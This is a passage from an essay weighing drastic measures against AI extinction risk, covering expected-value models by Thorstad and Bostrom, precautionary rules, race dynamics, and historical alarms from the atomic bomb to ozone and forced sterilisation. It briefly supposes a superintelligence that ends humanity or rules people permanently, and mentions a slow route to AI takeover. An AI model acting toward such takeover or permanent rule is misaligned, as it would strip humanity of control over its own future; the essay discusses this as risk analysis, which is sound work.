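In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the astronomical numbers. He argues that if humanity is and will remain in great danger, its expected future is short, so there is less to save. He makes this objection without rejecting fanaticism or denying that future lives count.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and suppose that the chance of extinction is r in every century. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is

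v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + ... = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four times as much as a single century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they are. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century itself plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The measure raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth

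fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting a risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, because the first reduction is ten times larger but protects a future that is ten times shorter. Even a measure that removed this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

Cutting a 10% risk by one percentage point means f is 0.1, so the measure is worth a tenth of a century. If a century is worth 8 billion lives, the measure is worth 800 million, ten times the figure when counting only people now alive. Using Bostrom's 10^16 lives instead would give 100 trillion. Under the model, then, there is still plenty of reason to reduce a 10% risk, but no longer a reason to prefer a minute reduction to every other good cause.

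Thorstad also tries versions of the model in which each century is worth more than the last, because there are more people or they live better. Reducing the risk is then worth more too. But with a steady risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century.

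His result depends mainly on assuming that the risk stays high. The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this risk for a weekend and then expects a long and happy life, and the other faces it for a year. The first should do almost anything to improve their chances, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left. In his model, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 of a century.

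Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds to expect a short dangerous period followed by a very safe future. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk enough. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but he finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence in control of Earth. He has more respect for Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. But Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who expect a catastrophe blame new technology.

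For lack of space, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most in this debate, that AI itself will end the dangerous period. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) separates background risks, which build up every year, from the risk of the transition to superintelligence, which people face once. Many who fear AI think of it as a one-time transition. If they are right, the dangerous period might last a single century. Cutting a 20% risk in that century by a tenth would then be worth about 20 centuries, assuming a later risk of 0.1% per century.

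However, a superintelligence that could keep every other risk near zero for thousands of years could probably also rule people for that long, and a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe too. The very large numbers therefore depend on a guess about how safe the distant future will be. Supporters of a drastic measure have a stronger case if they can justify it by counting only people alive now and perhaps the next few generations.

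### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

All these calculations need a probability, and many critics think nobody has a reliable one. Defenders of the precautionary principle (a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before scientists have established it) try to decide without one. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed one of the strictest rules in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology might destroy humanity, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one, because nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He would let leaders risk everything to prevent the worst evil, but not to achieve a better future.

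Stephen Gardiner, who works on the ethics of climate change, defends a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner applies maximin only under three conditions:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what maximin guarantees.
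- The other options have outcomes they cannot accept.

He also requires the threat to be realistic, which keeps out the mugger.

That requirement also helps answer an objection from Bostrom. He notes that some remote cosmic event could in theory wipe out humanity at any moment, so every option has the same worst outcome. Someone who followed maximin without limits would have to assume extinction was coming and choose whatever was best in that case, which he thinks would be to start partying.

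The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, whenever there are risks on all sides. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe protects some patients from side effects, but lets others die whom the drug would have saved. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein accepts limited precautions against catastrophes, as long as regulators also count the harm those precautions do.

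Thorstad gives an example in which the precaution might be worse than the threat. The technology to push a large asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Ord and others who worry about extinction therefore think developing the technology would be a bad idea.

AI arguably meets Gardiner's first condition, since Irving could not narrow his own estimate beyond 10–90%. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the world would lose by waiting and on who would build superintelligence if the cautious developers did not.

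### The cost of delayed cures

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might find cures for much of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk people now alive should accept for such cures. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette.

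In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. But the threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, much as Bostrom's earlier conclusion depended on the 10^16 lives. If superintelligence only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. Few people would swap a certain 40 years for a 4% chance of 1,400. Bostrom acknowledges that most would refuse even a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and some of his later models allow for this.

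The same death toll gives a rough estimate of the lives lost to a pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year. Suppose, very generously to the case for speed, that superintelligence is ready now and would prevent all these deaths from its first day. A year's pause would then mean 62 million more deaths, and would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction enough to save more lives than that in expectation.

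| Who counts | Lives at stake | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 0.8 percentage points |
| People now alive and future generations, if every century has a 10% risk | 80 billion | 0.08 percentage points |
| Bostrom's 2013 minimum for future generations | 10^16 | 0.6 millionths of a percentage point |

Bostrom's two papers seem to support opposite conclusions about delay because they count different people. In 2013 he counted everyone who might ever live, so almost any delay that made humanity safer was worthwhile. In 2026 he deliberately counted only people already alive, many of whom will die during a delay.

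How long they should wait depends on how fast the technology is becoming safer. Let m0 be today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and let m1 be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If safety work lowers the risk at a continuous yearly rate s, Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

If researchers remove a fifth of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.22 and the launch should come when the risk is 9.8%. His formula gives the following waiting times:

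| Risk at the start | 10% of remaining risk removed each year | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

So people who start with Hinton's 10% risk, and reduce it by a fifth each year, should wait five weeks and then accept a nearly one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. The wait is that short mainly because they hope to live for more than a thousand years. If success only raised life expectancy to 60 years, they should wait almost five years, until the risk had fallen to about 3.4%.

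Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, unless life after a successful launch would be much better than life now. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do. He also expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until it is built and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

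In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly in favour of accelerating AI under present conditions, a position he calls "abhorrent". A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper expects people to quote its calculation as support for speed, even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The reply there is that counting only existing people may be part of a more plausible view, and is worth studying for that reason. Bostrom also writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

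Delaying cures would nevertheless do real harm, and supporters of a pause should take that into account. Jonas's rule forbids risking humanity for a better future, so the prospect of cures would not justify the gamble. Gardiner's second condition is harder to meet, since someone with a fatal illness cares a great deal about what superintelligence might offer. A pause would do less harm if researchers could find many of the cures with specialised AI systems that it still allowed. The harm also depends on how soon superintelligence would arrive. If it is thirty years away, a pause this year delays few cures, but if it is a year away, both the danger and the cures are close.

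### A rival's lead

A pause can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Among many ways in which one could backfire, Bostrom lists work moving to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security that shifts it to the military. Suppose that a leading developer's system carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that pausing for extra safety work would lower this to 8%. But there is a probability q that a careless rival overtakes it during the pause, with a system that carries a 20% risk. The pause reduces the overall risk if

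8% × (1 − q) + 20% × q < 10%

which means q must be below one in six.

Jonas and Gardiner don't help much here. The bad prognosis is extinction whether or not the developer pauses, so maximin favors neither option. Gardiner's third condition fails because pausing has an unacceptable outcome too. This is Sunstein's objection in its simplest form. Someone has to estimate q, at least roughly, and the estimate will be open to the same complaints as Hinton's 10%.

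Developers can sometimes keep q low. In one of Bostrom's cases, the leading developer pauses on its own, uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, and resumes before anyone overtakes it. This needs no regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. The leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop too if it wanted to pause for longer.

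## What earlier alarms led to

Fear that a rival would get ahead has led to a drastic decision before. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) recounts that in 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt that one nuclear bomb, carried by boat, might destroy an entire port. Scientists urged the United States to build the bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build it first. By June 1945 some of them were writing that German scientists had apparently never got as far as the Americans. The scientists were right that such a bomb could be built, but they had largely overestimated Germany's progress. By then the first test was about a month away.

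For every earlier alarm, it helps to ask who gave the warning, what they predicted and by when, which drastic measure people urged or took, what happened, and how historians judge it.

### Atomic weapons, 1945 to 1950

On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck. Franck's committee delivered its findings on 11 June, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

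Many of the forecasts in the Franck Report (1945) are easy to check. The committee expected an arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to catch up fully. It also expected that within ten years, bombs weighing less than a ton could destroy over ten square miles of a city. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, also expected the lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

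The committee was less accurate about what governments would do. Its physicists knew how hard a bomb was to build, but had no special knowledge of how frightened governments behave. The committee thought that a country afraid of being outgunned might find a surprise attack irresistible, and might hide bombs in American cities beforehand. In case there was no treaty, it wanted experts to start studying immediately how to disperse the country's industry and the people of its big cities. It calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles, so no area of that size should contain enough to be worth attacking. The committee admitted that dispersal would be staggeringly difficult and would help only while bombs were scarce. The United States never tried it, and nobody has launched the kind of surprise attack the committee feared.

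Franck's committee preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, followed by an offer to renounce the bomb if other nations accepted international control. It suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. The government dropped two bombs on Japanese cities that August without a demonstration, but the idea of international control got surprisingly far. Under the American proposal of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote, an international authority would own and develop the technology, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His version added punishments for violators that no country could veto.

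The Soviet Union had shown little enthusiasm from the start. It put atomic energy last on a long agenda for the Moscow talks of December 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. It objected to admitting foreign inspectors in return for a promise that the Americans would give up their bombs later. Negotiations continued until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was not created until 1957, according to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

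Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about other powerful technologies, find that radical schemes can win broad support in the face of an existential danger. But that support "can be tenuous and cynical", they write in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Both sides could support the principle of control while protecting their own programmes. A case study in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that the negotiators had seen what the bomb did to two cities. People who want to control a future technology may have no such example.

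### Russell's threat of war

While the talks were failing, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous for opposing the First World War, argued that the West should form an alliance, demand that the Soviet Union accept international control, and go to war if it refused. He reasoned that sovereign states with atomic bombs would sooner or later use them on each other, and that the West could win a war quickly until the Soviet Union had a bomb, which would be soon. In 1947 he said the West had a year or two to do this.

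Others made the same argument more crudely. Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the public case for attacking the Soviet Union first. That case began with the claim that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons "will never be greater than at present". The same is true of any shrinking advantage, whether or not using it would be wise.

Scholars still disagree about what Russell was recommending. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes an outright call for war from an ultimatum, which the speaker may expect to work or to fail. Perkins reads Russell's public statements of 1945 to 1947 as ultimatums that Russell thought would probably work. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, objects even to calling this preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who doesn't want an execution but warns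 a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession.

Russell's private letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, is harder to defend. He wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", and added that war would be worthwhile even so, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*. In September 1945 he had told a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, and that he would not dream of advocating it. Less than three years later he was recommending a threat that he expected to end in war.

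In a talk at a London school that November, Russell said that if Soviet aggression continued there were three alternatives: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. The Soviet Union got the bomb, but the West did not submit, and the two sides never fought each other directly. Russell had not listed this possibility, although the American diplomat George Kennan had proposed something close to it in 1947. Kennan wanted patient containment of Soviet expansion, and he warned that open threats could leave Moscow unable to back down. Blitz considers Russell's case weaker because he never publicly debated Kennan or the other strategists of the time.

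Russell may still have been right about the danger. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that estimated a 61% chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 2011. If that is roughly right, the world's survival doesn't prove that Russell worried too much. A crude count of expected deaths might even favor a short war in 1948 over a 61% chance of a much larger one, but that count assumes that the West would have won easily and that the victors could have set up a lasting world government. Perkins accepts a critic's point that Russell was wrong in 1945 about how winnable such a war was, and nobody had good evidence about whether the victors could set up such a government.

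### Population, 1968 to 2015

Fears of overpopulation were already common when Russell was writing. *Our Plundered Planet* and *Road to Survival*, two books of the late 1940s, warned about population growth and soil erosion. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes their language as "dripping with racial prejudice". The best-known warning was *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne. It opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

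Famines killed people in Bangladesh and Ethiopia in that decade, but nothing on the predicted scale happened. World population has grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, yet food per person has risen because farming became much more productive.

Ehrlich also wrote that when an Indian official proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this coercion in a good cause.

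India had been running sterilisation programmes for years before his book. The coercion became much worse after June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and suspended civil liberties. Officials had sterilisation quotas to fill. Some withheld teachers' pay until the teachers brought in enough people, and others demanded sterilisation certificates from people seeking housing or loans. In a few places police rounded up men to be sterilised. Doctors sterilised about 2.7 million people in the financial year 1975–76 and more than 8 million in the next. The Shah Commission, an official inquiry held after the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, partly because of the sterilisations.

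In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly treats this story as part of a worldwide movement of experts, foundations and officials. He blames its leaders less for their arithmetic than for believing they knew other people's interests better than those people did. The men and women these leaders wanted to sterilise could not vote them out, at least until 1977.

China's one-child policy depended more directly on a forecast. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the policy to Song Jian, a specialist in missile guidance. On a trip to Europe in 1978, Song encountered the kind of computer modelling used in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that had warned that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued. His group then projected China's population over the next century. It calculated that the population would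 pass 4 billion by 2080 if women had three children each, but would peak at a little over 1 billion early in the 21st century and then fall steeply if they had one. The group considered a population of about 650 to 700 million ideal.

The projection of 4 billion used an outdated birth rate. Women in China had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the policy began. Greenhalgh argues that computers and the prestige of missile science made speculative numbers look exact. Chinese social scientists who favoured a slower approach, such as allowing two children spaced several years apart, lost the argument. In September 1980, the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under pressure or by force. The government announced the end of the policy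 in 2015, and China's population has been shrinking since 2022.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

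In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until people understood the hazards better. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put virus DNA into bacteria. The signatories gave no probability or date for a disaster. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

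About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories, and many experiments had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules in 1976. Its researchers also tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria caused infection far less readily than the virus itself. The institutes then relaxed most of the rules, and no epidemic has been traced to this kind of research.

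Berg looked back on Asilomar as a success that had earned the public's trust. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but came to think it was a mistake. Critics also point out that biologists dominated the meeting and that it set aside the technique's use in weapons. The Soviet Union was then building up a secret, illegal biological weapons programme, which no voluntary moratorium on openly published research could have restrained.

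The moratorium was hardly drastic, since it was voluntary and lasted about seven months. If the fear was exaggerated, some researchers lost part of a year and did a good deal of unnecessary paperwork. The moratorium was also easier to organise than one on AI would be, because most of the scientists worked in universities, many depended on the same public funders, and few companies had money at stake yet.

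### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

Also in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland expected the damage to build up over decades.

Official estimates of ozone loss varied widely. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would eventually lose around 16% of its ozone if it kept releasing CFCs at the same rate. By 1984 the academy had cut this to between 2% and 4%, and a sceptic could have said the alarm was fading. The next year British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% each spring, which no model had predicted.

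In September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence came in, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Poorer countries had more time and later received money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. According to the United Nations' 2022 assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, and in their model two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

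Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed afterwards that governments had acted before they had proof. They also had unusual advantages. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The first cut was moderate and the treaty required governments to review it regularly, so in 1987 they only had to decide whether the danger was bad enough to justify a first step.

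### The argument from failed prophecies

Sceptics about AI risk usually focus on the overpopulation scare. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, who said that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years". It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asks how many years must pass without the world ending before a prophet admits that his reasoning was wrong.

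The question is fair, but the article's example from Yudkowsky doesn't fit it well. He once wrote that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and the article adds the word "only". If those children reach that age, in 2027 or 2028, the prediction will have come true, even though it sounded gloomy.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a longer list in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. Writers of the early 1970s thought the Earth could not support 4 billion people. Lewis concludes that the fear of AI belongs with these earlier scares, "all of which have proven to be wrong".

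One of Lewis's examples, a pundit's 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, was much closer to the truth than he suggests. He answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years, but that figure includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis also makes a large exception to his rule by accepting that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, which means at least one technological alarm was justified.

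Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for the pattern behind the alarms and finds that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend. This is a large concession, because a fondness for stories of doom may explain why people believe a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

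*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes a wave of extinction fears in the 1920s, after a world war and a pandemic. In a Czech play of 1920, robots wiped out humanity. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote that mankind now had the tools to exterminate itself, and wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a township. Tyler Austin Harper, a literary scholar who studies the history of these fears, thinks that such panics spread from elites anxious about losing their position, and that people don't seem to be very good at predicting doom.

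His examples are more mixed than this verdict suggests. Two decades after Churchill's essay, a single bomb did destroy a city, though it was much larger than the orange-sized bomb Churchill described. Harper says that some panics came from faulty science and others, such as the nuclear fears of the Cold War, from "all-too-real threats". He objects to fatalism because people who think disaster is certain have no reason to try to prevent it. He wants governments to treat AI as an urgent public priority, so sceptics can't really count him as an ally.

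### How much a run of false alarms shows

A run of failed predictions, like a single failed prediction, counts more against confident forecasters than against tentative ones. Suppose that ten groups of experts each give a 90% chance of a different catastrophe, and none of the ten happens. If the estimates were right and the events independent, the chance of this would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If each group had instead said 10%, the chance would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, so ten failures in a row would be unsurprising even if every group had judged the risk correctly.

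The failed warnings are still some evidence. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that such 10% estimates are accurate or that the true risk is 0.1% each time. If the risk is 0.1%, ten failures are almost certain (99%), so after seeing them she should give the 10% estimates only about a 26% chance of being accurate. Her own estimate for the eleventh warning falls from about 5% to about 2.7%. This gives her a reason to discount Hinton's 10%, but not nearly as far as Huang's 0%.

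If the predicted disaster is extinction, even this discount is open to dispute, because any surviving historian will find that no past warning of extinction came true, however great the danger was. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* makes this point about an editor who wrote in 1945 that the world needed an international authority over the bomb to survive. If the worst happens, probably no one will be left to confirm she was right.

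Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning holds. In a well-known example from John Leslie, fifty trained marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. If they had hit her, she would not be alive to observe it. But it would be odd for her to conclude nothing from her survival, when the obvious explanation is that they meant to miss. By the same logic, humanity's survival is some evidence that the dangers were smaller than people feared.

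Smaller disasters give better evidence, because they leave witnesses. If technology often came close to ending civilisation, we would expect it to have sometimes killed, say, a tenth of humanity. No such disaster has happened since 1945. This isn't very reassuring about nuclear war, which might easily go from no deaths to hundreds of millions in a day. The same could be true of an AI takeover. But Kasirzadeh's slow route to catastrophe should cause growing damage along the way, so finding no such damage would count against it.

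### Disasters that someone prevented

A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people heeded the warning. Someone who saw only today's healthy ozone forecasts might conclude that Molina and Rowland were wrong. In 1963 President Kennedy's defence secretary told him to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years, and Kennedy predicted that there might be 25 by the end of the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, has given them up.

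Beard and Bronson treat this as a success and give some of the credit to scientists. They start with the Chicago physicists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and its Doomsday Clock, then turn to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and let scientists from both sides of the Cold War talk to each other. The conferences did background work for the treaties against nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. By some estimates, as many as 56 countries have at some time been able to start a nuclear weapons programme, and most never started one or gave it up.

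Their most striking example is the warning about nuclear winter in the early 1980s. The astronomer Carl Sagan and others calculated that soot from burning cities could block the sun and cause worldwide famine. Sagan published this in a popular Sunday magazine before the scientific paper came out, which annoyed many colleagues. The models were primitive even for their time, and scientists still argue about how much a limited war would cool the Earth. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told President Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence, and the two powers later scrapped thousands of missiles.

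Beard and Bronson are sympathetic historians. When they wrote, Bronson ran the *Bulletin* and Beard worked at the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. A leader who praises an astronomer at a summit may have had other reasons for wanting fewer missiles, such as the cost. Beard and Bronson do acknowledge that some scientists on their own side responded to the public's demand for exact figures and dates with claims that later events did not bear out.

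If forecasters could explain every failed prediction as a disaster averted, no evidence would count against them. It helps to look at places where people ignored the warning, or at a mechanism that scientists can measure. Scientists measured the chlorine in the stratosphere and saw it decline after the ozone treaty, which supports the claim that the treaty averted harm. The evidence doesn't support the same claim about forced sterilisation. India's campaign collapsed in 1977 and the country's population more than doubled afterwards, but the predicted famine still didn't come. Thailand's birth rate fell about as far as China's in the 1970s and 1980s without a one-child rule. The evidence on Kennedy's forecast is mixed. The treaties probably helped, but many governments may have decided that they didn't need nuclear weapons.

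### Which alarms to compare with

The track record of past alarms depends heavily on which ones are counted. No popular prediction that technology was about to end civilisation has come true. Scientists who warned about something within their own field have done better. The atomic physicists were right about the arms race and the chemists were right about ozone, though the biologists of 1974 were probably too worried. Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist, was outside his field when he made his forecast about agriculture.

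Both sides can use this distinction. Hinton, Bengio and Christiano helped to develop the technology they warn about, as the physicists did. But their forecasts of extinction also depend on how governments would react, which the physicists predicted poorly. Each of these groups of past alarms is small, and there is no correct one to compare with AI, so a reader who chooses the comparison after making up her mind will only confirm her view.

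Some comparisons with the past focus on the people building AI rather than those warning about it. An essay published by Common Dreams in December 2026 likens the heads of AI companies to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation. In 1960 Kahn calculated that a nuclear war might kill as many as 160 million Americans, and maintained that most survivors could still lead normal and happy lives. The essay describes AI executives as a similar small elite, calmly planning for a disaster they could help cause. It quotes Sam Altman's remark in 2015, shortly before he helped found OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

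The comparison with Kahn is unfair in one respect, because he tried to persuade Americans that their fears were exaggerated, while Amodei has publicly asked his own industry to slow down. The essay's other comparison, with the Manhattan Project, is more useful. The scientists had a respectable reason for building the bomb, because Germany might get it first. When that reason disappeared, nearly all of them carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. AI companies also say that they have to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Given this history, it seems worth checking now and then whether those rivals are as close as people assume, and deciding in advance what to do if they aren't.

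The essay concludes from this history that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. Scientists did influence the government when they asked for the bomb, but it ignored the Franck committee's request for restraint.

### Wrong forecasts and harmful remedies

People who cite Ehrlich against AI warnings often fail to separate his mistaken famine forecast from the terrible things done by governments that shared his fears. The forecast was wrong however governments responded, and forced sterilisation would have been a grave wrong even if the famine had been coming. Pessimists Archive overstates the link when it says that the governments of India and China adopted Ehrlich's ideas, since India's programme was older than his book and Song got his methods elsewhere. But the alarm did help to make coercion respectable, and the article is right that institutions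 such as the World Bank backed it.

| Who warned | The forecast | The measure | What the measure did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee, 1945 | Right about the arms race, wrong so far about a surprise attack | Scattering the big cities if no treaty came | Nothing, as no one tried it |
| Russell, 1945–48 | Right that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, wrong so far about a war | An ultimatum backed by war | Nothing, as no one tried it |
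| Ehrlich and others, from 1968 | Wrong about mass famine | Forced sterilisation and birth limits | Grave harm to millions of people |
| Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Probably too pessimistic | A voluntary moratorium, then graded rules | A short delay |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Right | A gradual end to CFCs | Let the ozone layer recover |
| Sagan and colleagues, 1983 | Still in dispute | Arms control | Fewer weapons |

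The table shows that a correct warning can come with a dangerous proposal, and that a mistaken warning can do little harm. Russell was right about the Soviet bomb, but following his advice could have started an atomic war. Berg's group was probably too worried, but its moratorium did little damage. In the two cases that went well from the start, people began with a limited step and changed it as they learned more. The Breakthrough Journal essay, whose editors know the environmental cases best, says that the necessary interventions are usually closer at hand and less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe suppose. Ozone fits that description. But six cases are too few to prove a rule, and people remember these six partly because they turned out so well or so badly.

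The closest parallel to Russell's ultimatum in the AI debate is Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that governments track sales of advanced chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Like the ultimatum, it is a conditional threat that its supporters hope nobody will have to carry out. They need to say whether they expect the other side to give in, a question Perkins raises about Russell. Russell's plan also depended on an opponent without atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had none until August 1949. Yudkowsky's supporters can't rely on that condition, because several of the countries that could host a rogue data centre already have nuclear weapons.

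## Judging the proposed measure

People who share the same fear have proposed measures ranging from a research programme to air strikes. It helps to read a proposal's text before judging it, because critics and supporters often argue about a stronger or weaker version than the one written.

### What people have proposed

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked for the tools to do so, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed too. Soares finds the statement too soft. He says that if experts gave a bridge the odds of disaster that they give AI, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz quotes this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to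 Pace* but defends the cautious wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come.

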